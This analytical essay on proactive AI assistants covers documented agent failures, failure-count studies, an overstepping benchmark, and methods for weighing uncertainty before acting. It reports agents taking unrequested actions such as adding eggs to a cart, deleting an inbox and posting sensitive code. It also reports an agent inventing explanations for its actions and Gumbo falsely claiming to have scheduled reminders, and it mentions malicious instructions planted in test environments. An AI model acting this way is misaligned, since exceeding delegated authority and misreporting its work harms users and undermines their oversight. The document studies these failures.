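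The egg order of November 2026 is the clearest execution error of the set. Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave his agent a photo of his shopping list, which had no eggs on it. The agent still put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online cart, and Smith checked out the cart himself. According to *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026), the agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith pointed out that there was no such line, it conceded that it had added them for no reason.

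The agent may have inferred from something else that Smith was short of eggs, in which case this was a wrong guess after all. But its own account doesn't support that, and it could find no note explaining why it had chosen four cartons. A language model asked about an earlier action usually produces a new guess from whatever records it has, so the agent's first explanation was no better evidence than its second.

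Smith could easily have removed the eggs while they were still in the cart. The cart was, in effect, a proposal, and Smith accepted it without noticing one of the items. Executives quoted in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively.

Better handling of uncertainty would probably have helped Choi, Olejnik and Stanton. It might also have helped the engineer at Meta, if the agent had considered whether it had permission to post. Reliable memory, separate accounts and ordinary checks on the agent's output would have been more useful for Yue, Mac and Smith.

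### What the counts can and can't measure

Incidents like these become public because they are embarrassing or funny, so they don't show how common each route is. Researchers have tried to count failures more systematically in two large studies.

Mittal and colleagues, whose survey of 73 users appeared earlier, also collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The posts came from eight communities about AI agents and language models, several of them devoted to programming. The researchers developed a list of 23 kinds of failure from the posts, then used a language model to label the whole collection. The labeling identified 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts.

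| Kind of failure | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected or agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Exceeding the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Failing to ask before a consequential action | 276 | 4.2% |
| Exposing information | 163 | 2.5% |
| Asking needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |

There are more cases of agents breaking instructions than of agents exceeding the task or failing to ask combined. This fits the impression from the incidents that many unwanted actions happen after users have made their wishes clear. We can't tell from the posts how many of those instructions had dropped out of the agent's context and how many the agent had disregarded.

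Complaints about agents failing to ask outnumber complaints about needless questions by 276 to 81, but the mistakes themselves may not occur in that ratio. Reddit has no record of how many tasks people gave their agents, so we can't calculate a failure rate. For the same reason, we can't tell what share of tasks went wrong from the 4,367 posts, which make up 2.7% of the collection.

A failure is also counted only if the user notices it and considers it worth writing about, and the labelling model then detects it. In a check against human judgements on 95 posts, the model was right 95% of the time when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that people had identified.

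The filters can make the rarer of two failures look more common. Suppose agents ask 1,000 needless questions and fail to ask 100 necessary ones. If users post complaints about 1% of the needless questions and 30% of the missed ones, Reddit will contain 10 complaints about needless questions and 30 about missed ones. These figures are invented, but the survey gives a reason to expect a bias in this direction. Participants rated the seriousness of needless questions at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that of exposed information at 4.14.

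Mittal and colleagues showed participants written scenarios for the 23 kinds of failure and asked whether they had experienced each one. The ranking by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would mean identical order). Participants' unprompted memories were also a poor guide to what they had experienced. Of the 16 participants who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure. The survey is a rough measure too, because only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure, and having experienced a failure once doesn't mean it happens often.

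Wang and colleagues worked from news instead of forum posts. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed in its dealings with people. They sorted these into 12 modes of failure, and one incident could belong to several. In 261 incidents, including the Operator purchase, the system had gone beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The researchers placed an OpenClaw agent's deletion of an inbox under a different mode, in which a person tries to regain control and fails.

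Their definition of an agent is broad. In 453 of the incidents, the person was involved at every step, as in an ordinary chatbot conversation, and in the other 242 the system took the lead. The system went beyond the request in 38% of the incidents in each group, but Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such comparisons, because the counts depend on which failures became public. They found that the form of the failure changed with the system's freedom to act. A system with less freedom, asked to make a headshot look more professional, might lighten the person's skin, while one with more freedom might spend the user's money.

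The collection is incomplete even as a record of publicised failures. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed around 230 in all. They also left out cases without an actual failure or harm. Choi's near-refund would probably not have qualified, although it is as informative about how assistants misread evidence as an incident that cost somebody money.

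### Where the 19.2% figure comes from

A benchmark avoids some of these problems because its designers know how many tasks they set. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the widely reported figure that AI agents exceed their authority in 19.2% of tasks. Its opening example resembles Yue's case on a smaller scale. A user named Emily asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but she hadn't asked the agent to archive or delete anything.

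Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions fell outside it. They turned the cases into tasks for agents in a simulated environment, then varied the setting, stakes and circumstances to produce 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply before reporting the correct fix, much like the incident at Meta.

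The environment didn't block the forbidden actions, because the study tested whether agents would hold back on their own. Every task could be completed without overstepping. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but didn't volunteer where the limits were. The researchers ran each task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its verdicts on overstepping.

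Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. That is too strong for everyday use, because each task was built around an action that some agent had already taken wrongly, and included a pressure to take it again. Two other features of the study could have made the figure too low. The judge checked only for forbidden actions that the researchers had listed, so it would have missed any others, and the tasks were short. The selection of tasks probably matters more, because most everyday requests don't contain that kind of pressure.

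Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the overall figure, since both sides faced similar tasks:

- **Completion.** Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. A user who judges an agent by whether the job got done would miss nearly all of the problem.
- **Reasoning effort.** The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. More thinking time didn't help on average.
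- **Harm.** In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. An agent that weighed costs properly should have been much more careful in the first group.
- **Attacks.** In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the environment contained a malicious instruction and 23.5% when it contained only ordinary pressure. For an assistant that reads email, this means that protection against fraudulent messages leaves a good part of the risk in place. A friendly message like Tom's can be enough.

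Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Agents consulted the user in only about a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. The difference in overstepping remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task. That doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because a task with an obvious boundary may prompt an agent both to ask and to hold back. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always refused proposals that went too far and, unlike Smith with his cart, never clicked through a request without reading it.

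All 286 tasks also begin with an instruction, so the agent had at least some wording to check its next step against. An assistant acting on Tom's email would have no instruction from Maya.

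## How can an assistant represent what it does not know about the user?

Without an instruction from Maya, an assistant that reads Tom's email needs some record of its own doubt, or it has no reason to hold back. Designers have used three main forms of record: a probability for each possible goal, a collection of sentences about the user with a confidence score for each, and a set of goals built to include the true one at a chosen rate. For Tom's request they might look like this:

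| Form | What the assistant might store |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Maya wants the move: 0.6. She doesn't: 0.4 |
| Sentences | "Maya is considering Friday for the budget review" (0.8). "Maya likes to keep Fridays free" (0.4) |
| Set of goals | Move the review, or not decided |

### A probability for each goal

Microsoft started the Lumière project in 1993 to work out what help users of its Excel spreadsheet needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first tested whether people could work this out. Volunteers did spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The experts didn't know what tasks the volunteers had been given. They could identify the volunteers' goals but were usually unsure, and sometimes a goal became clear only after a period of confusion.

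When the experts gave bad advice, volunteers took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more advice of the same kind. An assistant that learns from reactions could fall into the same loop. It might propose Friday to Maya, see her open Friday's calendar to check, and count that as evidence that she wanted the move.

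The team then built a prototype around a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to the clues they tend to produce and assigns probabilities to the links. A user who would welcome help is more likely to pause or search through several menus, but the network also allowed for pauses caused by distraction. The prototype used such clues to estimate how likely each of about 40 problems was at any moment.

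Tom's request needs only a tiny version of this. Take two possibilities instead of the three used earlier: Maya wants the move, or she doesn't (which now includes not having decided). Give the move a probability of 0.4 before she does anything, and assume that she would open Friday's calendar with probability 0.9 if she wanted the move and 0.4 if she didn't. Once she opens it, Bayes' rule gives

P(move | opens Friday) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6

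The strength of the clue depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.4, which is 2.25. The odds on the move were 2 to 3, and multiplying them by 2.25 gives 3 to 2. If Maya looked at Friday's calendar every Tuesday whatever was in her inbox, the ratio would be close to 1 and the belief would stay near 0.4.

Multiplying is right only if each observation adds new evidence. If Maya opens the page again a minute later, a second factor of 2.25 raises the probability to 0.77, and ten visits raise it above 0.999. But she may have reopened the page because she lost the tab. A screen recorder produces many near-duplicate observations like these, so an assistant that treats them as independent will soon be almost certain of something it has barely any evidence for.

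Clues about a user's goal also become less informative over time. For some actions in Lumière, experts set how long the clue kept its full weight and how quickly it faded afterwards, in some cases as a half-life counted in the user's later actions. Eventually the action no longer affected the calculation. An alternative is to model the goal itself as something that can change. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) compared methods that assume a fixed goal with methods that allow it to change, using moving targets that switched destination. The fixed-goal methods missed the switch, while the others recovered quickly.

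The same thing would happen with Maya. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.99 to "doesn't want the move", then she changes her mind and opens Friday's calendar. If the assistant assumes her goal is fixed, the probability of "move" rises only to 0.02. If it allows a 10% chance that her goal has changed since the last observation, the probability rises to 0.21. Neither figure justifies sending an invitation, but an assistant that allows for change will need far fewer further clues to recognize that she now wants the move.

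Lumière also kept a separate probability that the user would like help now. The prototype offered unrequested help only when this probability passed a threshold, which users could adjust with a "volume control". Microsoft left this estimate out of Office '97. The Office Assistant covered thousands of goals but considered only the latest few actions, and it provided Lumière's inferences only when the user asked for help. The paperclip's notorious interruptions therefore can't have come from Lumière's estimate of whether help was welcome. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch the screen, again separates whether to help from what to help with. The assistant first predicts whether the user needs help, and then what the user intends.

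The main weakness of this form is that somebody has to write the list of goals. Forty problems may cover a good part of a spreadsheet program, but nobody can list everything a person might want from an inbox. If Maya would like Tom to run the review without her, and the list contains only "move" and "keep Thursday", those two goals will still get all the probability. Adding "something else" to the list helps, but the designer then has to specify how likely each clue is when the goal could be anything.

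### Sentences about the user

General User Models (GUM), the system that Shaikh and colleagues tested on email and screens, stores ordinary sentences instead of a fixed list. Whenever the user types or clicks, GUM takes a screenshot, and an image-reading model describes the screen's contents and the user's actions in text. A filter then tries to remove anything the user wouldn't expect GUM to keep. The remaining text goes through three steps.

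In the first, *propose*, a language model writes what the observation suggests, then a statement about the user, then a confidence from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to a maximum of 1. The model has instructions to be conservative, because the user may have only glanced at a program on the screen. It also scores each statement's rate of decay.

The *retrieve* step looks for older statements on the same subject. A keyword search finds candidates, and the system adjusts their ranking for age and variety so that repeated versions of one fact don't crowd out other facts. A language model then labels each candidate as practically the same, related or unrelated.

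In *revise*, the model sees the old and new statements with the evidence for both, and rewrites them. Shaikh and colleagues give an example about their first author. The old statement, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", had a confidence of 6, as did a new statement that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model revised them to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Revision can also lower confidence when statements conflict. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays in the store, but searches don't normally return it.

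Sentences can record details that a list of goals would miss, such as "Maya tells her manager before she moves a budget review". Each sentence also links to the observations behind it, so the assistant can show what it is based on. An and colleagues suggest using such links for explanations. The user can correct a specific reason, such as "You accepted this on the last three workdays", but "I am 72% confident" gives them nothing to correct.

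But the confidence scores don't follow Bayes' rule. A language model writes them, and it can give 0.7 to "Maya wants the review moved" and 0.6 to "Maya wants to keep Thursday". The ice cream example shows how far the scores can be from calculated probabilities. If the two observations were independent evidence for one claim, and each alone would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.6, together they would justify 0.69. If the claim had started at 0.1 and each alone would still raise it to 0.6, together they would justify 0.95. The system gave full confidence to a stronger claim than either of the originals.

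### Which way the decay score runs

The paper is inconsistent about decay. In the text, "is a Ph.D. student" has a score of 1.0 because it lasts, and "is debugging a memory leak" has 0.6 because it doesn't, so a high score means a durable statement. The retrieval formula runs the other way. It multiplies a statement's relevance by

exp(−α × 2 × age in days)

where α is the decay score, so a high score makes a statement fade faster. Putting the text's own scores into the formula gives an absurd result, which disappears if α is one minus the score:

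| Statement | Score in the text | Relevance left after a day, formula as printed | Relevance left with the score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a Ph.D. student | 1.0 | 14% | 100% |
| Is debugging a memory leak | 0.6 | 30% | 45% |

Other parts of the paper don't settle the matter. The instructions for scoring suggestions define 10 as useful in the long term, which agrees with the text. In the ice cream example, the model merged two incidents with decay scores of 4 and 2 into a general habit with a score of 1. A habit should last longer than an incident, so this agrees with the formula. The software's documentation, GUM's *Models API Reference*, lists a "decay factor" without giving its direction. If the text's scores are right, the reversed version is clearly the sensible one, but the paper doesn't specify which version ran in the studies. Anyone reusing the design should check, because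 the wrong direction would make an assistant lose track of Maya's lasting habits before her passing ones.

In either direction, decay affects only how easily the system finds a statement. An old sentence, once retrieved, has the same confidence as when the model wrote it, whereas in Lumière an old clue gradually loses its influence on the probability. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent may also lose track of uncertainty by retrieving a low-confidence memory without its confidence. "Maya may prefer Fridays (0.3)" then comes back as "Maya prefers Fridays".

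### Testing the claim of good calibration

In the email study, each of the 18 participants judged ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They judged 76% of the full system's statements correct. Its Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that couldn't retrieve older statements. Accuracy was about the same in both, so retrieval improved the confidence scores much more than the statements. In the five-person screen study, accuracy was 79% and the Brier score was 0.28.

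Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated in both studies. One way to test this is to compare the system's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the average accuracy. If a share p of the statements is true, that forecaster's score is p × (1 − p).

| | Email, full system | Email, no retrieval | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements judged correct | 76% | 73% | 79% |
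| Brier score of the system | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Brier score from always stating the average | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

On email, the full system did about as well as the constant answer, since the difference of 0.01 is within the margin of error of 0.03. On screens it did much worse, and would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 0.5 every time. Shaikh and colleagues report that the errors came from too little confidence. This is consistent with the score, because an assistant that gave every statement a probability of 0.45, when 79% were true, would score about 0.28.

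The comparison is a little unfair to GUM, because the constant forecaster requires the average in advance and gives true and false statements the same score. GUM's scores apparently do distinguish them to some extent, since participants judged every email statement with the top score correct. That is encouraging, because an assistant would be most likely to act on the statements with the highest scores. Still, if the 180 statements were spread evenly over ten confidence levels, only 18 would have the top score, and 18 correct out of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 85%.

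The researchers sampled statements across levels of confidence and across time, so unusual confidence levels may have counted for more than they would in daily use. The 76% and the 0.17 may therefore not hold for everything the system wrote. Averages over people can also hide a participant for whom the scores were badly off, and the screen result comes from five people who knew the researchers or their acquaintances.

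Participants also accepted statements that are true of most adults, such as that somebody "values their privacy" or was "aware of the risks associated with investing". People readily accept flattering or general descriptions of themselves. One participant praised the system by suggesting it could replace zodiac signs. A score of 76% on such statements doesn't imply that the system would score 76% on specific questions, such as whether Maya wants her budget review moved.

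Other systems may not score their confidence as cautiously as GUM does. Lin and colleagues report that language models usually overstate their confidence, often in high, round numbers. In their own tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat an estimate based only on the step number. If an assistant's scores are merely too high or too low, it can correct them by comparing past scores with outcomes, but those outcomes must come from the situations in which it will use the scores.

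### A set built to contain the true goal

*Conformal prediction* uses past outcomes more directly. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that such sets will contain the true answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. The guarantee holds even if the underlying probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities lead to larger sets.

Maya's assistant could calibrate using 99 earlier meeting requests for which it eventually learned the true goal. For each request, it subtracts the probability it had given the true goal from one, so a higher score means it had considered that goal less likely. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the ninetieth as its limit. If the next request is like the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the limit.

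If the limit is 0.85, the set includes every goal with a probability of at least 0.15. Under the original three-goal belief (0.60 for "move", 0.12 for "keep Thursday" and 0.28 for "not decided"), the set contains "move" and "not decided". With a limit of 0.65 it would contain only "move", and with a limit of 0.90 it would contain all three.

An assistant can use the size of the set to decide what to do next. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a rule for chatbots. The chatbot proceeds if the set contains one goal, asks the user to choose if it contains two to seven, and asks the user to rephrase if it contains more. The method was tested on Dutch-language messages to a bank, with 61 possible goals and a target of including the true goal 90% of the time. It rejected 11% of the messages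 as too ambiguous. For the rest, the set contained the true goal 91% of the time. It held a single goal in only 25% of those cases, and when the chatbot asked the user to choose, it offered 3.46 options on average. Always listing the five most likely goals also included the true goal 91% of the time, but every customer would have had to choose among five.

On a public collection of cleaner requests covering 150 goals, the set contained only one goal 97% of the time. The bank's figures are probably a better guide to real messages, but even the bank's customers had typed out what they wanted. Tom's email and a glance at a calendar would leave more possible goals.

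The 90% is an average over cases, so coverage can be lower for the requests where errors do the most harm. Suppose 80 of 100 requests concern lunches and 20 concern budget reviews. If the assistant covers the true goal for 78 lunches and 12 reviews, it meets the target but misses on 40% of the reviews. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) describes a picture-search system that addresses this by calibrating each type of query separately. The system also uses the size of the set to decide whether to answer or ask. But separate calibration leaves less data for each type. With a 90% target, the assistant needs at least nine past cases of a type before it can exclude any goal, and if Maya has four budget reviews a year, collecting nine takes more than two years.

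Other recent work applies the method to narrower questions than what somebody wants from their inbox:

- *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) has a robot act on a spoken or written request if the set contains one option, and otherwise ask a person.
- *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (2026) builds a set of routes that should include the one a traveller really takes, which may differ from the one the software suggested.
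- *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) draws a region of the screen around an agent's predicted click. This covers errors about where a button is, but not about whether the user wants anyone to press it.

### One user who keeps changing

The argument about the 100 positions assumes that the new case could have come anywhere in the sequence. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases would make no difference. Requests from thousands of bank customers in one season may be nearly exchangeable, but Maya's history isn't, because she changes jobs, gets a new manager, and grows tired of Tom's rescheduling.

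Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) showed in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that giving recent cases more weight reduces the damage from gradual change. But this also lowers the effective number of cases, which makes the coverage less dependable, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. If each case has 10% less weight than the one after it, even an endless history counts as only about 19 equally weighted cases.

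Another remedy adjusts the target as results come in. After each miss the assistant makes its sets larger, and after each success slightly smaller. *Green SARC* (2026) tried this on limits for the cost of running AI agents. Limits calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases when applied to long ones, above the 90% target, which meant rejecting work needlessly. Continuous adjustment brought coverage to 90.0%. An assistant whose sets were too large in the same way would list too many possible goals and ask too many questions.

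However, that system soon received feedback on the result of each step. Maya's assistant often won't learn what she wanted, particularly if it acts without asking and she doesn't complain. Adjustment also requires many cases. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes a way to adjust faster, but someone who gets one meeting request a week provides little data for adjustment.

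Lin and colleagues note that an agent's earlier decisions also affect the situations it meets later, which standard conformal methods don't directly cover. If the assistant keeps accepting Friday meetings for Maya, Tom will suggest more Fridays. A software update can also invalidate the calibration, even if Maya hasn't changed. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that a different model configuration can produce different scores for the same tasks, so a limit of 0.85 set with the old configuration may no longer give 90% coverage.

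Finally, the calibration cases need correct answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the coverage guarantee may fail when the correct label is ambiguous. Listing "not decided" as a goal handles the obvious cases. It doesn't help if Maya made up her mind about the move when she saw the proposal but says afterwards that she had wanted it all along.

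### A true statement and a wanted action

Even when these records are accurate, they aren't enough to determine what the assistant should do. One participant in the screen study agreed that they were unhappy with their job, but they may not have wanted software to look for vacancies. The same participant liked planning trips, so they probably wouldn't have wanted a complete honeymoon plan, however well it fitted the facts. GUM had recorded that preference too, so the suggestions were limited to a few ideas.

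An assistant's confidence that a statement about the user is true can differ greatly from its confidence that the user wants it to act. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Maya wants the review moved", and that when Maya wants a meeting moved, she wants software to send the invitation 30% of the time. The probability that she wants the invitation sent for her is then 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. Gumbo, the proactive assistant built on GUM, therefore separately estimates whether the user would value a suggestion. The email study measured only confidence that statements were true.

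Conformal sets also leave out whether the user wants the assistant to act. A bank's chatbot or a robot can reasonably proceed when one goal remains, because somebody has asked it for something. But if the only goal left in Maya's set is "move the review", she may still prefer to write to Tom herself. The designer can split the goal into "move it for me" and "I'll move it" to represent her limits on what the assistant does, but the assistant then needs past cases that show which of the two she meant.

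## When is a guess good enough to act on?

An assistant will rarely be certain that Maya wants it to send an invitation for her, so it needs a threshold for how probable that must be before it acts. The threshold depends on how much she gains if the assistant is right and how much she loses if it is wrong. LookOut, a 1999 Microsoft scheduling prototype, applied this reasoning to email.

### How LookOut handled a message

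Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a system that worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, a text classifier first estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature of a text, such as a word or phrase, and adds up the weights to classify the message. The developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

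LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or went ahead, depending on the probability. When it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, but left the user to edit and save it.

LookOut also did less when its confidence was lower. If it couldn't identify a day, it showed the most relevant week and let the user take over. A wrong guess did little harm because the user was usually near the right place in the calendar. Tom's "Could we do Friday instead?" names a day but no time, so a cautious assistant could open Friday's page without proposing ten o'clock.

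Horvitz gave no figure for how often the classifier was right, and its probabilities may be too high for real email. Half of the training messages were about scheduling, probably a much higher share than in a normal inbox. Suppose the real share is one in ten. A message with a 0.6 probability of being about scheduling in the training set has odds of 3 to 2. In the real inbox, the odds would be nine times lower, which is a probability of about 0.14. LookOut continued to collect examples from its user's own email, so retraining could correct this over time.

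### Deriving the action threshold

Let p be the probability that Maya wants the assistant to send the new invitation. For now, suppose she would want this whenever she wants the review moved, so that p is the 0.6 calculated earlier. Horvitz's method gives each of the four possible outcomes a value between 0 and 1. The values here are illustrative:

| | Maya wants it sent | Maya doesn't want it sent |
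|---|---|---|
| Send the invitation | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing is still worth 0.5 when she wants the invitation sent, because she can send it herself. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected utility of each response:

Send: 1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

Do nothing: 0.5 × p + 0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.4p

The two are equal when 1.2p = 0.7, so the action threshold is about 0.58. Above it, sending is better than doing nothing.

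The same steps work for any four values. Call the difference between the rows in the first column the gain from a wanted action (1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5), and the difference in the second column the loss from an unwanted one (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7). Then

action threshold = loss / (loss + gain) = 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58

Only the ratio of loss to gain matters. If both doubled, the threshold would stay where it is.

### Adding a question

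An assistant that can also ask has a third option. Let asking be worth 0.85 if Maya wants the invitation sent and 0.75 if she doesn't. Each figure is 0.15 below the best outcome in its column, so these values treat a question as a fixed cost of 0.15. They also assume that Maya answers and that the assistant then does what she wants. The expected utility of asking is

0.85 × p + 0.75 × (1 − p) = 0.75 + 0.10p

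Comparing this with the other two responses gives two new thresholds:

- **Asking or doing nothing:** 0.75 + 0.10p = 0.9 − 0.4p, so p = 0.30.
- **Sending or asking:** 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.75 + 0.10p, so p = 0.79.

The assistant should do nothing if the probability that its guess is right is below 0.30, ask if it is between 0.30 and 0.79, and send the invitation if it is above 0.79. At a probability of 0.6, asking has an expected value of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for sending and 0.66 for doing nothing. The original threshold of 0.58 no longer affects the decision, because asking is better there than sending or doing nothing.

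The probability p should be the probability that the user wants the assistant to take the action, which can be much lower than the probability that the user wants the outcome. In the earlier example, the assistant was 95% sure that Maya wanted the review moved but only 29% sure that she wanted the invitation sent for her. The 29% is just under the lower threshold, so the assistant should do nothing.

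### When the mistake can't be undone

Suppose one of the guests would give Thursday's slot to somebody else as soon as the invitation arrived. The value of an unwanted invitation then falls from 0.2 to 0, and the expected utility of sending becomes p. Sending beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.64, and beats asking only when p is above 0.83. The threshold between asking and doing nothing stays at 0.30, because it doesn't depend on the value of an unwanted invitation. The assistant therefore asks in some cases where it would previously have sent the invitation.

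The shift is fairly small because 0 is not very far below 0.2. Some mistakes, such as sending a confidential budget to a customer, are far worse. If an unwanted action were worth −5 on the same scale, the assistant would need a probability of 0.97 before acting without asking. A designer can rescale the numbers to fit between 0 and 1, but then the ordinary outcomes would all be close to 1. Someone who fills in the table by intuition, with round numbers spread evenly over the scale, will probably understate how bad the worst outcomes are.

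People also seem to consider both how uncertain they are and how bad a mistake would be. In the experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (2026), participants asked more clarifying questions when they were more uncertain, especially when acting without asking could have serious consequences. The paper also distinguishes errors that waste time, such as an overlong answer, from errors that may be irreversible, such as breaking down the wrong door.

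### Letting a language model set the values

LookOut had one service to offer, so its designers could supply default values for every outcome. An assistant that can suggest almost anything needs values for suggestions nobody has thought of yet. Gumbo, the 2025 assistant built on General User Models, gets them from a language model. When the system writes a new statement about the user, the model produces five possible suggestions. It estimates the probability p that the user would find some value in each one, and gives three scores from 1 to 10:

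- **B**, the benefit of the help
- **C_FP**, the cost of a false positive, meaning the disruption if the user doesn't want the suggestion
- **C_FN**, the cost of a false negative, meaning the harm if the user needed help and got none

Shaikh and colleagues adapted Horvitz's calculation. Interrupting is worth pB − (1 − p)C_FP, and staying silent is worth −pC_FN. Gumbo should interrupt if

pB − (1 − p)C_FP > −pC_FN

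Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p(B + C_FN + C_FP) > C_FP, so the rule is

p > C_FP / (B + C_FN + C_FP)

This is the earlier formula, with C_FP as the loss and B + C_FN as the gain, but the scoring makes it rather permissive. If all three scores are equal, the threshold is one third, because two of the three count towards interrupting. If the model scores the benefit to Maya of moving the meeting at 6, the cost of missing it at 5 and the disruption at the maximum of 10, the threshold is still only 10/21, or 0.48, and Gumbo would interrupt her at 0.6.

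The two scores in favour may also overlap. A language model asked how helpful it would be to move the meeting, and then how much Maya would suffer without that help, could easily count the same saved effort in both answers. If B already covers the whole gain, the threshold should be 10/16, or 0.63, and Gumbo should leave her alone.

### Why a good rule still let too much through

Shaikh and colleagues found that many suggestions would sometimes still pass the threshold for being shown. They attributed this to the calculation treating each suggestion as if it were the only one, when the value of a further suggestion depends on how many others the user is seeing at the same time.

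Suppose, for example, that ten suggestions each have p = 0.4 and every score is 5. The advantage of showing one over staying silent is 0.4 × (5 + 5) − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so all ten pass. But suppose each suggestion shown makes the next one more irritating, raising its C_FP by 1. The second then has an advantage of 0.4 and the third −0.2, so only the first two are worth showing. A program that scores each suggestion separately will still show all ten.

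Gumbo's designers limited it to one suggestion per minute using a token bucket, a method from computer networking in which each item sent uses up a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. This crude limit prevents a flood of suggestions, but it would still allow 480 in an eight-hour day and doesn't ensure that the best ones get through.

### What five people thought of the suggestions

Shaikh and colleagues gave Gumbo to the same five people whose screens General User Models observed. Gumbo only monitored their screens for the first 24 hours, then made suggestions for four days. Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and every participant had at least one they were excited about. One participant got a moving plan that accounted for their budget, roommate and move-in date. Another got instructions for turning on Gmail notifications, which they had never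 managed to do. Two of the five asked to keep the system afterwards.

About 21% of the suggestions were reasonable ideas but poorly executed. For example, Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders so he could follow a basketball game during work, but it had no access to a tool that could issue reminders. Other suggestions were premature or redundant.

These results are encouraging about what such an assistant can find, but they don't test the decision rule. Nobody rated the suggestions that Gumbo held back, and nobody compared its rule with a simpler one, such as showing only suggestions with a probability above 0.5.

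The failures in execution show that the formula should also include the assistant's chance of success, since the user benefits only if the assistant can do what it offers. If Maya wants help with probability 0.6 and the assistant succeeds four times in five, the probability of a useful result is 0.48. A language model that overestimates its abilities will make too many offers, even if its estimates of what the user wants are accurate.

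### The right suggestion at the wrong moment

LookOut's designers had already tried to avoid premature offers. They recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduling tools themselves. This time increased with message length, then levelled off. By default, LookOut waited about as long as a typical user would need for a message of that length before offering help. It could also learn one person's reading habits or wait for a fixed time the user chose.

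This approach can estimate when Maya has finished reading Tom's email, but not whether she is free to deal with it. She went straight back to her report, and a question at that point could take up much more of her time than the few seconds needed to answer it. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. People who switched to their email in response to an alert took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the applications they had left. Those who had responded to the alert at once then took about 16 and a half minutes more to resume the suspended work.

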